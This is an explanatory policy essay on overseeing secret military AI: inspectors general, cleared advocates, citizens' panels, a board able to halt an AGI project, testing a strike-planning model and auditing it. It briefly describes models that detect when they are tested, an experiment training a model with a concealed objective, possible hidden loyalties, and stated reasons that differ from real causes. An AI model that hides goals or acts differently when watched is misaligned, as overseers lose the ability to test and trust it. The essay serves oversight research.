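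The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating matters that involve intelligence or operational plans, though Congress must then be told. A president can also remove the inspector general. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general one night in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that existing inspectors general know enough about AI. She suggests a special inspector general for a government AGI project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

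Inspectors depend on staff willing to talk. American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but an engineer may have good reason to worry about a model without being able to say exactly what it will do. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also describes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel reviews and must resolve a technical objection. She suggests letting a stand-in argue the case so that the objector stays anonymous.

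In August 2026 OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products to public bodies that oversee national security work. It plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and actions behind an AI-assisted decision. The reviewers would keep control of their evidence and findings, and only authorised officials could see them.

An inspector with a million log entries could use such a tool, but OpenAI also sells models to the Pentagon for its classified networks. If the inspector used one OpenAI model to search the records of another, both might miss the same kind of mistake. An office that relied on free credits might hesitate to criticise the company that provided them. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". An inspector could test this by planting known violations in the logs and comparing how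 many OpenAI's model and a competitor's model find.

### Public comment and the duty to answer

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite public comment, but the law exempts military functions. The Pentagon could adopt a rule about unlawful orders without inviting public comment. Advisory committees must usually meet in public, but they can close a meeting to discuss secrets, and the rules for these committees don't apply to those that advise the CIA.

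Purchasing is a partial exception, because agencies normally have to invite comments on procurement rules that impose costs on suppliers. The 2026 defence act uses this route for security, requiring the Pentagon to work with industry and universities on standards for protecting AI systems and then to change its purchasing rules or take similar action. If the Pentagon put its rule on unlawful orders into the same regulations, the public could comment on it, though most comments would probably come from contractors.

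The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated December 8, would write the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board into law. It would also change the advisory role of JASON, a group of scientists, many with security clearances, who have studied defence problems for the government since about 1960. A board established by law would be harder for a secretary to abolish, but it could still only give advice.

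The Defense Innovation Board took comments in 2019 without having to reply to them. Another federal body has a better arrangement. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews safety at nuclear weapons plants, and the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations even when it rejects them. If the ministry had to answer comments on its strike-planning model in the same way, the replies might look like this:

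| Who comments | What they want | The ministry's reply | Where the reason appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights lawyers | Refuse every doubtful order | No: this would block about eleven lawful orders for each unlawful one | In public |
| Soldiers | No long waits under fire | Yes: the model will wait only for a fixed time | In public, with the time itself in the annex |
| An allied government | Let its legal officers halt a strike in a joint operation | Yes, for operations it takes part in | In a letter to the ally, with a public summary |
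| The model's supplier | Let the company's own filter block orders too | No | In a secret letter to the committee and the inspector general |

The last reply is the most open to abuse, since officials could call any awkward reason secret. The ministry could at least publish how many replies it had classified. Readers might trust the rest if it had classified three out of 200, but if it had classified 150, they would know that the consultation had mostly failed.

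### Cleared reviewers and advocates

The American surveillance court shows that a secret reviewer can miss serious mistakes when it hears from only one side. Congress created the court in 1978 to approve or refuse national security wiretaps. Its judges usually heard only from the government, and between 1979 and 2012 they refused about a dozen of some 34,000 applications. That count understates their scrutiny, because officials often changed or withdrew weak applications before a ruling. Still, in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications the court had approved to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign.

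The court had also let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls. After Edward Snowden revealed this, an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled in 2015 that the law did not allow the collection. The same year, Congress told the surveillance court to pick at least five outsiders eligible for security clearances. The court had to appoint one when a case raised a new or significant legal question, unless the judge thought it inappropriate.

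These advocates have made some difference. In 2018 they helped persuade a judge that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were inadequate, and the FBI had to change them. But agents did not reliably follow the rules. According to a court opinion released in 2023, they made more than 278,000 improper searches over several years, some of them after the change.

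A similar advocate could read the strike-planning model's secret annex and argue on behalf of the people who live near the targets. Somebody, such as a judge or an independent board, would have to hear the argument, and the advocate would need a right to appear. The surveillance court's advocates take part only when a judge appoints them, and they can't appeal on their own.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has more freedom to choose its subjects. Its five members have access to classified material and review counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014 a majority concluded that the phone records programme was illegal and had made no concrete difference in any investigation of a threat to the United States. That summer the board found another large surveillance programme mostly lawful and useful, which makes its criticism easier to believe.

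But the board published both reports after Snowden's leaks had made the programmes famous. Its mandate covers terrorism, so it might have no authority over a model for planning a war against another state. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one member, two short of a quorum. A future president could do the same to any AI board whose members lacked firm legal protection from removal.

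### Asking practitioners and citizens

People who have worked in national security can give informed opinions about limits on military AI without discussing any secret system. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them between April and July. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the American government, typically for about ten years.

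When asked which uses of AI should be off limits, 96 percent of respondents said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70 percent would forbid AI from starting military action that could escalate between states. Smaller majorities supported limits like the two Anthropic had insisted on, with 56 percent favouring a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation and 52 percent favouring a ban on AI in mass surveillance.

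Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine points, so neither of the last two figures shows a clear majority. This sample was not random, because the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, invited 350 people through professional contacts and their suggestions. It paid $150 to those who finished. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the work. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to take part, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge.

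The written answers may be more useful than the percentages, because they describe conditions the respondents had seen firsthand. Many said the government lacks the expertise to test AI systems independently and must rely on the companies that sell them. Some called the loss of oversight by military lawyers and inspectors general potentially "deeply catastrophic". If they are right, a ministry that sends doubtful orders to a lawyer would be relying on an office that is getting weaker.

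Citizens' panels can address questions of values. Officials choose a few dozen people by lot, give them several weekends with experts of different views and ask for recommendations. The panel for the strike-planning model would not need to know that the model exists. Officials could ask it, "How many lawful strikes should an army be willing to delay to stop one unlawful strike?" Members could hear from pilots, military lawyers and people who have lived through air raids, including foreigners, who normally could not sit on the panel.

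Suppose the panel accepts up to twenty delays. Only someone with clearance can find out whether the real system causes eleven or 110, so the panel's answer would have to go to a committee or an inspector who can compare it with the secret test results. Officials could also steer a panel by choosing its question and witnesses.

Governments often fail to adopt what citizens' panels recommend, even on subjects that aren't secret. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a stronger system. It has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and its parliament must discuss the panels' recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them. No government is publicly known to have consulted such a panel on the rules for a secret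 weapon.

### A board that could stop the project

The reviewers described so far can mostly only make recommendations, but Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to halt a centralised American AGI project. The project's engineers would have to give the board a safety case before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to new systems or data. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Any engineer who saw an immediate danger could have a training run paused, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

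The proposal would give a few people real power, whereas Kokotajlo's plan would let ten thousand researchers test the models without giving them such power. A small board is easier to get through security clearance, and it can act on what it finds. But it may miss problems that a larger group would catch, and the best-qualified candidates may already work for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses will likely be necessary, but a president who feared a rival would find them hard to accept.

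She would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to elected leaders. This limits the board's power, but somebody else would still have to decide whether the benefit justifies delaying eleven lawful strikes.

### Testing the trained model

A rule in a document has no effect if the model did not learn it. Testers can check by giving the model plainly unlawful orders in a simulation and counting how many it carries out. If the law allowed it to carry out at most 2 in 1,000, the model would need to refuse about 1,500 varied orders in a row before testers could be 95 percent confident that it met the standard. This is because a model that failed at exactly that rate would have a 0.998<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row, which falls below 5 percent at about 1,500 tests. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 refusals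 in a row.

Testers also need to include lawful orders, to measure how often the system wrongly objects, and orders of doubtful legality, for which the system should request clarification. Military lawyers would first have to agree on the correct response to each order. Even then, the results would apply only to orders like the ones in the test, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

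Hidden loyalties are harder to find, because testers don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. The experiment was small and tested only one objective, but it suggests that outsiders who can only use a model under supervision could easily miss a loyalty to a general or a company. To check for such loyalties, a ministry would have to let a few cleared testers examine the weights.

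The Pentagon's office for independent weapons tests is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would have it check that autonomous and AI systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The draft act would also set up a store of reports on failures and near misses, and require systems to record the data and logic they used to select targets. An inspector investigating a bad strike would need both, though the reasons a model writes down are not always the real cause of its choice.

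Private auditors are another possibility. In September 2026 six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the terms as companies policing themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

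The companies can't extend these audits to military versions just by signing. An auditor can test the commercial model that the Pentagon starts from, but a company isn't allowed to show secret training data or prompts to someone without clearance. For the adapted version to be audited, the Pentagon would have to give the auditors security clearances and access. It could also require the supplier to confirm, with a fingerprint of the weights, that the model in use is the one the auditors tested.

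### Memo, contract or statute

Even a good rule may not last long, depending on where the government writes it down.

| Where the rule is | Who can undo it | How quickly | What outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secretary's memo | That secretary or the next one | In a day | Nothing, unless someone publishes or leaks the change |
| A department directive | The department's leaders, or the president | Usually in weeks or months | For the one on autonomous weapons, a briefing to Congress within 30 days |
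| A contract | Both sides together, or the department by ending it | In days, if both agree | Whatever the two sides choose to release |
| A statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses alone | Usually in months | The new text, a debate and recorded votes |

The first and last rows differ mainly in how many people have to agree. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety with a signature on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and told him to review it every year. OpenAI's contract was easy to tighten in March because both sides wanted to, but a supplier that needs the business could agree just as quickly to loosen its contract.

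The two chambers' summer drafts of the 2027 defence act differed in how much they would put into law. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the House committee would have given the department a year to update its own policy, including procedures to identify the commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate committee would have put much more into law, including human supervision, a way to stop the system, compliance with the law of war and a ban on AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A future secretary could rewrite the department's policy but not the law. The Senate draft still relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition.

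Congress may also be slow to correct a mistake in a statute. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to review them. For the strike-planning model, a permanent law could require the refusal of plainly unlawful orders, independent tests and a reply to comments. The waiting time for a lawyer could stay in a directive, since soldiers and engineers will need to adjust it as they learn.

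Someone must also be able to enforce the law. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their messages. A villager whose house a secret model had selected as a target would find it even harder to prove. A statute on secret AI therefore has to name an inspector, board or advocate who can see the records and take the ministry to court.
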